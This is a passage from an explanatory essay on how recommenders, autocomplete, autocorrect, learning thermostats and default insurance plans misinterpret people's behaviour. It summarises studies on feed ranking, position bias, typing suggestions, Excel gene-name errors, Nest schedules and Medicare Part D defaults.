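The two Facebook algorithms differ in more than the speed of the choices they learn from, and the researchers couldn't inspect either one. The researchers asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend, so the two results adjust for different things.

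The audit is some evidence against the simplest revenue explanation, since the same company runs both algorithms and only one showed a bias. But a company that wanted quick reactions for the money they bring would rank posts by them, which would produce the same bias in News Feed. The audit therefore supports the claim that hasty choices are a poor guide to what users want, but it can't establish whether Facebook mistook those choices for preferences or didn't care about the difference.

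#### Twitter's ranking against no ranking

A chronological feed is a natural unassisted baseline for a social network because it shows what users would see without ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared it with Twitter's engagement-based ranking in a preregistered audit. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. By their own account, users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected to those in the chronological feed.

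Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may have given people more posts that agreed with their existing views. The audit can't show whether Twitter took engagement as a sign of satisfaction or as a source of income, because the feed would look the same either way.

#### How much use people would rather avoid

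Both explanations require a gap between how much people use social media and how much they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated this gap in *Digital Addiction*, using a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. One of the two interventions let people limit their own future screen time. It reduced their use substantially, even though people who were happy with their habits would have had little reason to set limits.

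The researchers fitted a model of habit and self-control to the results and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If someone spends an hour a day on social media, a platform that counts every minute as equally wanted is wrong about roughly 19 of them. They also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to the habits they are forming. This matters because, in the two-selves model, only foresight protects the user from net harm.

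The 31% estimate depends on the researchers' model. It also doesn't measure the effect of ranking, since people could lose track of time on a chronological feed too. Because the experiment studied users and not companies, it can't show whether platforms mistake this unwanted use for a preference or knowingly profit from it.

#### Young adults as feed designers

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts from low-quality ones, but they hadn't engaged more with high-quality posts while scrolling.

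In a later interview, each participant arranged a feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional young people. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Compared with the engagement ranking, the participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and participants found them more satisfying. The mix of political views was similar in both. That is reassuring given Milli and colleagues' worry about stated preferences, but the evidence is thin because it comes from 20 people arranging feeds for someone else.

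Kim and colleagues excluded people who showed no gap between their reactions and their coins, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. Everyone also saw the same engagement feed, which a real platform would have personalised. The researchers built that feed themselves, so the comparison doesn't include a platform's revenue goal. The result suggests that ranking by engagement, whatever the motive, departs from what these people value, but it can't explain why real platforms rank the way they do.

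### Are stated preferences any better?

Most of this evidence of harm relies on what people say they want, which may also be wrong, for example if people give answers that make them look good. Agan and colleagues consider whether users hid a preference for their own group. They asked 50 participants what the study was about, and none mentioned race. To hide a bias, users would also have had to keep a running tally over 60 posts. The researchers also argue that dishonest answers should have distorted the results for People You May Know. This argument is weaker, because people have little reason to lie about how familiar someone is.

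People can also sincerely choose for the person they would like to be. Whoever ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* stated a preference for it, but leaving it unwatched for four months was also evidence of what they wanted. Anwar and colleagues allow for this by letting temptation affect ratings as well as choices. They assume only that people give enrichment more weight when rating something than when choosing it. If so, ratings are a better guide than clicks, but still biased.

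Lazar and colleagues set a higher standard, "considered preferences", meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. A rating someone gives in a few seconds during a video call may not meet this standard either, and Bernheim and Rangel would call it just one more choice made at a particular moment.

Surveys can still be useful when they are too few or too noisy to rank posts by. In the two-selves model, a platform can learn a lot from whether people report more or less benefit after longer sessions. If the impulsive self tends to outlast the reflective one (p > q) and items are worth less than twice the time they take (v < 2W), longer sessions go with lower benefit. If both inequalities are reversed, longer sessions go with higher benefit. The platform only needs the direction of this relationship, so it wouldn't matter if all the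 survey answers were somewhat too high. Using surveys to minimise the time people regret would be worse, because regretted time is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

### Position bias, a misreading that engineers could correct

People click more on whatever is at the top of a list, partly because many of them never reach the bottom. A system that doesn't correct for this position bias will count the extra clicks as evidence of quality and keep the same items at the top, where they will collect more clicks.

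D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, measured the effect with 370 Americans, who each chose one article from a list of ten on four political topics. The researchers shuffled the order at random, so the articles at the top were no better on average than those at the bottom. The top article received 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. For 204 of the participants, each article also showed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares. Articles with the most likes received 21% of clicks, compared with 7.2% for those with the fewest.

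They fitted the choices with the noisily rational formula, using a utility with three parts:

U = political match + β × (10 − rank) + γ × ln(likes)

The political match, which depends on the reader's stance and the article's, is the only term that reflects a preference about the content, yet like counts alone predicted people's choices better than political stance alone did. A recommender that left out the last two terms would attribute their effects to the articles. Nobody in this experiment was ranking for revenue, so it isolates the errors that would come from simply counting clicks. But it didn't test a working recommender, so it can't show which fault does more damage on real platforms.

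To correct for position bias, a ranking system compares each item's clicks with the number an average item would get in the same place. Suppose article A is at the top of a list and gets 150 clicks from 1,000 readers, while article B is at the bottom and gets 100. Based on the experiment's figures, an average article would get 178 clicks at the top and 78 at the bottom. A's score is 150/178 = 0.84 and B's is 100/78 = 1.28, so B is the better article despite having fewer clicks.

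Only the choice model has changed, not the goal or the clicks. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues cite work on position bias as a success story. Researchers measured the bias by tracking search engine users' eyes, and their findings improved search rankings even though no one could reconstruct everything a searcher had in mind.

Position bias is relatively easy to correct for because a platform can shuffle a list and measure the effect without knowing what anyone wants. The platform has no similar way to find out whether an hour of scrolling was a lapse. Even for position, a single correction may not suit every list. D'Ignazi and colleagues found a clear effect of rank overall, but not for articles about climate change. Like counts are harder to correct for because, outside an experiment, a popular article may be better.

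### When personalised rankings help

Learning from behaviour can also leave people better off, even when the company wants to make money from them. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* analyses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some shoppers personalised rankings and others a uniform ranking based on bestsellers. Shoppers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

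The researchers then used a model of search to estimate what the retailer's algorithm was optimising for. The audits of Facebook and Twitter didn't estimate the companies' goals. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the value shoppers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. A partly wrong goal therefore doesn't have to cause net harm. But the gains were uneven, as Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, so some shoppers may not have benefited.

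Shopping may also suit this approach better than scrolling. A shopper compares products, pays for one and can often return it, so a purchase is probably more deliberate than a click on a post. But the study uses its own choice model to turn searches and purchases into consumer surplus. If that model treats whatever people buy as worth its price to them, it will count an impulse purchase as a benefit, just as it would count every bag of Doritos the smart pantry's owner chose to buy.

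## Why can accurate autocomplete slow people down or change what they write?

Accurate autocomplete can slow people down or change what they write, even though it looks like a safe kind of help. The next word a person enters shows within seconds whether the prediction was right, whereas an hour of scrolling doesn't show so clearly whether a recommender's predictions were right. Better predictions should also save more keystrokes and help people write faster, and people can ignore any suggestion they don't want.

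This reasoning depends on a model of how people choose, which Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) describe in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* as an "idealized user". This user has a complete sentence in mind before typing, accepts any suggestion that matches what comes next, and otherwise types the next letter correctly. Chitnis and colleagues add a penalty for reading each suggestion. Most autocomplete systems omit this penalty and show any suggestion whose probability passes a fixed threshold, as if reading a correct suggestion took no time or effort and the person always accepted it at once.

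### What suggestions cost to read

In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, Quinn and Zhai (2016) asked people to copy text on a keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when their probability passed a threshold. When the keyboard showed suggestions more readily, people used fewer keyboard actions and liked it better, but they were slower on average.

Keystroke counts leave out most of the work of using a suggestion, because the person also has to look at it, read it, decide whether it is right and select it. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026), which introduces a simulated typist, points out that mobile typists already divide their attention between the keyboard and the text, and that the list of suggestions gives them a third place to look. In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed and Errors*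 (2020), Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze studied 170 people and found that word prediction saved an average of 3.43 characters per phrase but took two seconds longer than typing the word.

More accurate suggestions help less than one might expect. *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption of Word Suggestions* (Roy, Berlioux and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 36 people each copied phrases on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone, with suggestions that were 10%, 50% or 90% accurate. Accuracy was the share of keystrokes a person would save by accepting every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared. For comparison, the researchers calculated that Apple's suggestions would score 55% with one shown at a time and 69% with three.

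When suggestions were 90% accurate, people saved more than 60% of their keystrokes on the phone but only about 15% on the desktop. Suggestions never made people faster on the desktop, where they could already type 76.5 words a minute. On the phone and tablet, suggestions helped only slow typists, and only when the suggestions were very accurate. With suggestions, most people typed more slowly than they had in a short test without them. When suggestions were 10% accurate, the fastest typist typed 79 words a minute slower and saved 4% of their keystrokes.

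Roy and colleagues also cite an observational study of 37,370 volunteers, in which people who used word suggestions typed more slowly on average. Slow typists may rely on suggestions more, so this comparison can't show that the suggestions slowed anyone down. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* adjusts for natural typing speed among 15,162 mobile device users. Slower typists did use suggestions more often, but using them also slowed these typists down further.

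Suggesting whole phrases could save more typing, but phrases take longer to read. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people each wrote four emails in an editor that offered zero, one, three or six phrases at a time. GPT-2, an early language model, generated the phrases, which were up to four words long.

| Phrases offered | Average time to write the email | Average time to choose a phrase |
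|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 seconds | – |
| 1 | 188 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 3 | 209 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| 6 | 247 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

Each extra phrase added about 610 milliseconds to the time people took to choose one. At the desktop speed in Roy and colleagues' experiment, typing four words takes 3.1 seconds, less than the time people took to choose from three phrases. People may have spent some of that time deciding what to say, which they must also do when they type. For the whole email, the increase in time was statistically significant only with six phrases.

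Autocomplete does make some people faster. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people captioned photographs on touchscreen devices. Overall, they typed faster with suggestions than without, though the benefit was smaller for faster typists and some of the fastest slowed down. They were composing their own text, so they didn't have to keep looking back at a phrase to copy. The predictions also came from a model trained on photo captions, and may have suited the task better than an ordinary keyboard's.

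### When a suggestion is worth showing

Chitnis and colleagues weigh the time a suggestion saves against the time it takes to read. They measure both in units of the time needed to write one character. An accepted suggestion saves its length, L. Reading costs α for each character, and moving the eyes to the suggestion and back costs β, whether or not the person accepts it. If the suggestion is right with probability p, and the person accepts it whenever it is right, then

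expected gain = p × (L − αL − β) + (1 − p) × (−αL − β) = pL − αL − β

Their starting estimates were 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 for the eye movements and 521 to write a character, so α = 40/521 and β = 60/521. For a five-letter suggestion, the reading and eye movements take about as long as writing half a character. Showing it saves time if 5p is greater than 0.5, so the suggestion only has to be right about 10% of the time.

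This calculation assumes that accepting a suggestion takes no time. Suppose deciding to accept it and selecting it take as long as three keystrokes. A correct five-letter suggestion then saves only two keystrokes, so p has to exceed about 0.25 for the suggestion to save time on average. A three-letter completion never saves time, even if it is always right, because accepting it takes as long as typing the letters.

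The threshold also depends on how fast the person writes. The 521-millisecond figure, equivalent to about 23 words a minute, came from a system that detects handwriting from the electrical activity of muscles. The table uses the same reading times but varies the writing speed. The two fastest speeds are those Roy and colleagues measured on phones and desktops.

| Words per minute | Time per character | Lowest p that pays if accepting is free | Lowest p that pays if accepting costs three keystrokes |
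|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 ms | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 521 ms | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 29.9 (phone) | 401 ms | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 76.5 (desktop) | 157 ms | 0.33 | 0.83 |

If accepting takes three keystrokes, a five-letter suggestion with a 50% chance of being right would save the phone typist time but slow the desktop typist down. Using one threshold for both would be wrong for one of them, however well the system predicted words.

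#### Measured reading costs

Chitnis and colleagues then measured how much reading suggestions slows typing, with nine people who use computers at work. Each typed 42 sentences with and without suggestions. The researchers found 3,968 cases where a person typed the same key after the same letters in both conditions, and compared how long the key took.

Suggestions delayed typing much less than the researchers had assumed. A suggestion delayed the next key by an average of 21 milliseconds, and longer suggestions caused no more delay than short ones. The delay was about 9 milliseconds for correct suggestions and 50 for incorrect ones. With these delays and the original writing speed, a five-letter suggestion is worth showing if it has a 2% chance of being right. When the researchers put the measured delays into their simulation, the best policy was to show the top suggestion every time.

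These low figures don't necessarily contradict the experiments in which suggestions slowed people down, because they leave out every moment when someone pressed the key to accept a suggestion. The researchers compared only moments when the person typed the same letter in both conditions. Layout may also matter, since these suggestions appeared in the line of text, where people were already looking, while Roy and colleagues put theirs in a separate bar. The study also had only nine people copying set sentences, so we can't infer much from it about other people or free writing.

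Chitnis and colleagues also considered whether a system should sometimes hold back a worthwhile suggestion because one more letter would allow a better one. In theory this can help, but mainly when the burden of reading suggestions is several times higher than their starting estimates. Even then, planning ahead changed the system's choice in only about 2% of situations. With the starting estimates, their best trained system beat a fixed threshold by a margin small enough to be chance.

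### Slower but easier

People who type more slowly with suggestions may still be right to keep them on, for example if they care more about effort than speed. In the captioning experiment, people rated their mental and physical effort about one point lower on a seven-point scale when they had suggestions. When asked which keyboard helped them most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times, the one that showed only confident suggestions 101 times, and the one without suggestions 20 times.

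Quinn and Zhai found that people preferred to see suggestions more readily, although Chitnis and colleagues cite them for the claim that users don't want suggestions all the time. The two studies that asked people what they preferred therefore support frequent suggestions, at least over a short session.

These preferences may partly reflect a mistake about speed, though. About 15% of the people in Buschek and colleagues' study praised the suggestions for efficiency, yet no number of suggestions made writing significantly faster. People who keep suggestions on only to save time may be worse off without realising it, while those who know that suggestions slow them down and like them anyway suffer no net harm.

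Suggestions can also help people find something to say. In the email study, 22% of participants said the phrases gave them inspiration, and 9% said they helped when they were stuck. People writing in a foreign language seemed to benefit more. Non-native speakers took an average of 215 seconds with one suggestion at a time and 234 without any, while native speakers took 148 seconds with one suggestion at a time and 140 without any. These differences between the groups may be due to chance, but non-native speakers also used more of the suggested words. A designer who tested only native speakers, and only for speed, might remove a feature that other users value.

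People with motor impairments were the original users of word suggestions, and they may have the most to gain. If each keystroke takes more than a second, as in the first row of the table above, even an unlikely suggestion can be worth reading. But Roy and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which suggestions slowed down people with spinal cord injuries, even those who typed with a stick held in the mouth. The researchers concluded that the mental effort of using the suggestions outweighed the benefit. More recent studies have found gains with better prediction algorithms and with a trackball text-entry system.

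### When the text isn't decided yet

The idealized user decides on the whole sentence before seeing a suggestion. If real people did this, suggestions could change how fast they write but not what they write. Research on writing suggests that people choose many of their words as they write, so a suggestion can appear before they have chosen.

The captioning experiment tested this by comparing what people wrote with and without suggestions. Arnold and colleagues called a word predictable if it would have been among the keyboard's top three suggestions before the person typed its first letter. They applied this definition to every caption, including those written with suggestions switched off.

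| When suggestions appeared | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.62 | 7.93 | 6.69 |
| Always | 13.86 | 8.31 | 5.55 |
| Only when the model was confident | 13.36 | 7.53 | 5.83 |

With constant suggestions, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption. Arnold and colleagues think suggestions sometimes replaced the word a person would have used, such as "man" instead of "hitter", and sometimes led people to skip a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis", accept it and never type "green". The researchers found at least one place where this could have happened in 69% of the captions written without suggestions.

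Wanting to save effort doesn't fully explain why people wrote shorter captions with suggestions. If they had only wanted to type less, their captions should have been shortest without suggestions, when they had to type every letter.

It is less clear whether the suggestions made the captions worse. The task was to write specific and accurate descriptions, and an exploratory analysis found signs that constant suggestions led to fewer adjectives, especially colour words. But nobody rated the captions for quality. The ones written with suggestions had fewer typos, and shorter captions might also be better.

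If someone accepts "man" when they would otherwise have written "hitter", the keyboard records a correct prediction, so no one could see this change in the keyboard's own records. Its measured accuracy can improve because people are writing what it predicts.

Longer suggestions probably have more influence. In *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, Arnold, Gajos and Kalai (2016) found that people treated single words as predictions of what they would type but phrases as suggestions about what to say, and that phrases affected the content more. In Buschek and colleagues' birthday emails, people used phrases containing "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", 14 times as often without suggestions as with them. With suggestions, they more often wrote that they hoped the recipient was doing well.

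#### Suggestions that take a side

Suggestions can also change people's opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, cites earlier experiments in which biased language models changed both the views people expressed in their writing and those they held afterwards.

A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested this with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. Participants wrote about public questions while an assistant offered autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that both the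 participants' writing and their later survey answers moved towards the assistant's position.

Most participants were unaware of the influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they warned some participants about the bias, but those participants' attitudes still shifted. It is therefore risky to rely on people to reject suggestions that don't match their views.

The researchers chose the assistant's bias, so these experiments don't show how much an ordinary assistant would shift people's opinions. A company that deliberately built in such a bias would be making a goal error. But an assistant can also favor one side without anyone intending it. If its designers assume that people accept only what they already meant to say, they will see no reason to check for such a bias.

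A change of opinion also may not always be a harm, since a suggestion might contain a good argument the writer hadn't considered. As with recommenders that change people's tastes, someone has to decide whether to judge the result by the person's earlier views or their later ones.

The effect on readers is easier to assess, because writers usually want readers to understand their views. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports five studies in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions, with and without help from one of three leading AI models. The AI's help distorted how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. The researchers used nearly three million ratings to train systems that steer the AI's output closer to the writer's stance, and tested whether people would still want the help.

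*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tests nine language models for shifts in a consistent direction when they draft posts on contested topics or improve posts people have written. LinkedIn already offers a feature for improving posts. If many people use the same model, small shifts in one direction could add up, whereas random mistakes would tend to cancel out.

### Corrections that nobody notices

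Autocorrect changes people's words without their approval, so they have to notice and undo its mistakes. On a phone they can often do this, because the wrong word appears where they are typing. Alharbi and colleagues found that fixing a wrong autocorrection took 5.5 seconds on average, and that autocorrection had no significant effect on overall typing speed.

People can miss an unwanted automatic change and publish it, as has happened with spreadsheets. Excel converts entries that look like dates into dates, which is what most people want when they type "March 1". But MARCH1 and SEPT2 are also the names of human genes, and Excel turns them into 1-Mar and 2-Sep. Researchers first described the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) checked Excel files published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of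 the 3,597 papers with lists of genes, 704 (19.6%) contained such errors.

Excel's guess about what people mean is probably right for most users. The mistake in the model of human choice is the assumption that the other users will notice when the guess is wrong. Excel gives no warning, and a gene list can have thousands of rows. In some files, both the authors and the journals missed errors in the first few lines.

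Automatic corrections need to be more accurate when people miss some of the mistakes. Suppose a correction saves two seconds when it is right, and undoing a wrong one takes 5.5 seconds. If people notice every mistake, the feature saves time if more than 73% of its corrections are right. Now suppose they miss half of the mistakes, and each missed one later wastes an hour of somebody's time. The feature then has to be right about 99.9% of the time to save time overall.

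How much harm the gene errors do is uncertain. Some scientists argue that they rarely affect a paper's conclusions. But other researchers reuse the gene lists, and 166 of the 987 affected files contained nothing else that would identify the original genes. Without the conversion, the names would have stayed as users entered them, so it left those users worse off, even if the damage was often small.

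Publicity did little to solve the problem. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) checked 11,117 papers published between 2014 and 2020 and found errors in 30.9% of them, with no clear decline after 2016. The figure is higher partly because the study covered a wider range of journals and partly because its improved search also detected genes that had turned into five-digit numbers. These numbers appear because Excel stores dates as the number of days since the start of 1900.

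The first fixes came from outside Excel. The committee that names human genes changed MARCH1 to MARCHF1 and SEPT1 to SEPTIN1, and the makers of LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, stopped their software from converting gene names. In 2021, Excel still converted the old names and had no setting to prevent it, though users could format the cells as text beforehand. In October 2023, Microsoft added settings to turn off automatic conversions, including those to dates. Renaming did not protect many other gene names. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable names across 104 groups of organisms. Some conversions seem to depend on the computer's language. In a few files, the gene AGO2 had become 2 August, perhaps because "ago" is short for August in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

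## What goes wrong when an assistant sets the default?

A wrong default stays in force until someone changes it, unlike an autocorrect mistake, which affects one word. An assistant that sets defaults has to work out which past actions people want repeated, and what it means when they leave a setting alone. It may treat a one-off action as a standing preference, for example by heating the spare room every night because a guest once slept there. It may also treat inaction as approval, and conclude that someone likes a setting they have never noticed. The two mistakes can combine if nobody turns off the spare room's heating and the assistant takes that as confirmation.

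### Learning a routine from an exception

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a schedule in about a week from the temperature changes people made, and then kept adapting it. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought one. In ten of the households, someone also kept a diary for three weeks.

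One man said in February 2012 that his Nest worked well, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the household turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat treated the change as a daily preference, and he said he couldn't "train it to make different assumptions."

The thermostat recorded only the temperature changes people made and when they made them, so it could not distinguish a change for a visitor from a change of habit. This is a choice-model error, because a thermostat with the same objective and data on the visit would have returned to the old schedule when the visitor left.

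Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said its learning didn't work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. People who adjusted the temperature to suit changing circumstances tended to have more trouble, as we would expect if the device treated every adjustment as part of a routine.

Slower learning would not have pleased everyone. One participant called his Nest "arrogant" because it changed back the temperature he had set for the evening. A thermostat can err in how long it keeps a change today as well as in whether it repeats the change tomorrow.

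Some people changed their behaviour to suit the device. One man adjusted his Nest thermostat constantly in the first week because it was fun, then found that it had recorded a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased the schedule and limited himself to about three changes a day. Once people hold back like this, leaving the temperature alone no longer shows that they are comfortable.

The Nest also treated a house as empty if its sensor detected no movement for about two hours, and switched to an energy-saving temperature. One participant was working at home when the house reached about 80°F (27°C). He turned the feature off, and a week later found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out.

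This was a small study of an early product. Nearly all the main users were men, and most participants were affluent and good with technology. Most were satisfied with the Nest overall, largely because it was much easier to use than their old thermostat. One woman used to wear a sweatshirt indoors in summer because the old controls confused her. The study therefore shows how a learned default can go wrong, but it doesn't show that these households would have been better off without the device.

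#### What later versions changed

Later software is slower to change an established schedule. According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, the thermostat still learns from every adjustment at first, but once it has a schedule, people have to make a change on more than one day to affect it. A guest who stays for one evening should no longer alter the schedule, but one who stays for a week still could.

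Suppose a household starts turning the temperature down in the evening on 100 occasions. Twenty are the start of a new routine and 80 are exceptions, 16 of which last more than one day. A thermostat that learns from the first adjustment is wrong 80% of the time. One that waits for a second day responds to 36 of the changes and is wrong about 16, or 44% of those it responds to. Waiting longer would screen out more exceptions, but people with a new routine would have to keep correcting the schedule in the meantime.

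The fourth-generation model also lets owners choose how much the thermostat does on its own. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, it can change the schedule and notify the owner, suggest changes for the owner to accept or reject, or leave the schedule alone. If an owner ignores the notifications, the changes take effect under the first setting but not under the second.

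Yang and Newman had proposed "exception flagging", which would let people mark an action that the device should not learn from. They warned that people may not know at the time that they are making an exception. The closest feature in the newer thermostats is a button that holds a temperature for a set period. Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* recommends it for visitors, among other uses. Earlier learning thermostats don't have this button. A hold at an ordinary temperature lasts at most 24 hours, so the pregnant daughter's family would have had to renew it every day. Google doesn't specify on that page whether the thermostat learns from a hold.

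### When people override the default

Even a default that people choose for themselves can disappoint if its designers misjudge what people will do next. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) reports an experiment with a thermostat that households programmed themselves. The thermostat didn't infer a schedule from their behaviour, so the experiment tests only predictions about how people respond.

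The researchers randomly assigned 1,385 volunteer households in California to receive a free smart thermostat or keep their old one. They then compared up to 18 months of meter readings with the engineering predictions that energy companies use to justify subsidies. The simplest of these predictions compare a smart thermostat programmed to save as much energy as possible with an old one left at a fixed temperature.

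| Energy | Predicted change | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
| Natural gas | −4.0% | +1.70% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

Neither estimated change is statistically significant. The ranges, calculated from the paper's standard errors, provide much stronger evidence against the gas prediction than against the electricity prediction. The electricity estimate is too imprecise to rule out a saving of 1.3%.

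Overrides may explain why the savings didn't appear. Logs from 372 of the thermostats show that people programmed schedules averaging about 79°F for cooling and 64°F for heating. These should have saved energy, since the US Department of Energy recommends 78°F and 68°F. But people also overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy. An app made this easy, since they no longer had to walk to the thermostat.

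Households that programmed more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than households without the device, which is closer to the savings engineers expected. But people who program a thermostat carefully may also be keener to save energy, so Brandon and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the schedule.

The experiment did not find the expected energy savings, but this doesn't show net harm, because it measured energy use and put no value on comfort. If the thermostat keeps a household warmer when it wants to be, for the same amount of energy as before, the household is better off. The overrides suggest that people cared about more than saving energy, which the engineering predictions did not account for.

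When someone overrode the schedule with a setting that saved energy, the thermostat asked whether to make the change permanent. Asking avoids guessing whether the change is an exception. But asking only about energy-saving changes is a decision about goals, because it will move the schedule towards lower bills even if the owner would rather be comfortable.

### How little silence reveals

The thermostat owners intervened often, but people can also put up with a bad default for years. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studied low-income members of Medicare Part D, the American drug-insurance programme. When they join at 65, the programme randomly assigns them a default plan from those that would charge them no premium. The plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover, and members can switch in any month.

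Only 16% chose a different plan before their cover began, and the rest went into the plan they had been given. Five years later, 45% had made an active choice at least once.

The members might have stayed in their assigned plans because they liked them, or because switching was too much trouble. One of the programme's rules makes it possible to test this. If a plan's premium rises above the government subsidy, the programme moves the members it had assigned there to another random plan unless they object. When the premium was just below the subsidy, fewer than 1% of these members changed plans. When it was just above, about 97% did, almost all of them because they did nothing and were reassigned. They could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month. The researchers estimate that this new charge explains at most a quarter of the difference.

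Most people in both groups probably did nothing, but an assistant that treats silence as approval would conclude that people in the first group preferred their old plan and people in the second preferred their new one.

#### What passivity cost

The members the programme reassigned cut their drug spending by 6.4%, or about $213 from a base of $3,329, compared with those who stayed put. Some may have switched to cheaper drugs that worked just as well. If every drug were a perfect substitute for the others in its class, the fall would be 2.1%, which Brot-Goldberg and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

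The size of the loss depended heavily on which plan a person happened to get. For each person, the researchers ranked the available plans by the share of that person's existing prescriptions they covered. People whose new plan was in the bottom fifth of their ranking cut their drug spending by 12.6%, while everyone else cut theirs by 4.3%. Among the tenth of people whose options differed most in coverage, those with a plan in the bottom fifth cut their spending by nearly 30%.

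People with bad plans would have learned of the problem when the pharmacy told them their insurance no longer covered a prescription. But among the most exposed tenth of people, only 7.6% of those with the worst-fitting plans made an active choice within a year, compared with 3.4% of those with the best-fitting plans.

Suppose an assistant has put someone from this group in a plan and thinks the plan is equally likely to be best-fitting or worst-fitting. People stay in the best-fitting plans 96.6% of the time and in the worst-fitting ones 92.4% of the time. If this person stays, the probability that the plan fits well rises from 50% to 96.6/(96.6 + 92.4) = 51%. If they leave, the probability that it fits badly rises from 50% to 7.6/(7.6 + 3.4) = 69%. Leaving is therefore much better evidence about fit than staying, though few people leave.

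An assistant using the noisily rational model would treat staying as a choice. With β = 1, it would infer from the 92.4% who stayed that a worst-fitting plan is better than the alternative by ln(92.4/7.6) = 2.5. That is more than twice the canteen customer's preference for salad, even though the plan cut people's drug spending by nearly a third.

#### Weighing the cost or not noticing

People who stay in a bad plan may have decided that switching isn't worth the effort. If so, the effort limits how much they can lose, because they will switch once the loss outweighs it. If they aren't paying attention, there is no such limit.

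Brot-Goldberg and colleagues calculated how large the effort of switching would have to be, in dollars, to explain the choices of the most exposed tenth. Assuming people value drugs at their price, 3.4% of this group would find switching effortless, 4.2% would put the effort between $0 and $1,040, and 92.4% would put it above $1,040. It is hard to see why so few people would fall in the middle, especially since returning to the old plan required no search.

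If some people always found it easy to choose and others always found it hard, the same people would choose every time. The researchers tested this on 32,852 people whose plans had closed and who therefore all received a new default. If this effort explanation were right, about 4% would have made an active choice on one occasion but not the other. In fact, 26.5% did. Of those who had chosen their previous plan themselves, only about a quarter made an active choice when it closed.

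The researchers conclude that attention mostly comes and goes for reasons unrelated to what is at stake. They can't rule out that the effort involved varies over time, as with bouts of fatigue, but people would then have to be tired enough to ignore losses worth hundreds of dollars. In practice, that would be much the same as not paying attention.

These defaults were assigned at random, not inferred from members' preferences. That makes the study good evidence of what it means when people leave a default in place, but not of how well an assistant would choose plans. If an assistant chose better than chance, the same passivity would keep people in plans that suited them. Maine already assigns plans according to the drugs people take, which is closer to what an assistant would do, but the researchers excluded it because their data don't record those assignments.

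The members were also older, poorer and often sicker than most users of consumer technology. The thermostat owners, by contrast, overrode their settings more than once a day. A designer can't assume that leaving a default unchanged means the same thing in both groups.

### When a tailored default beats a forced choice

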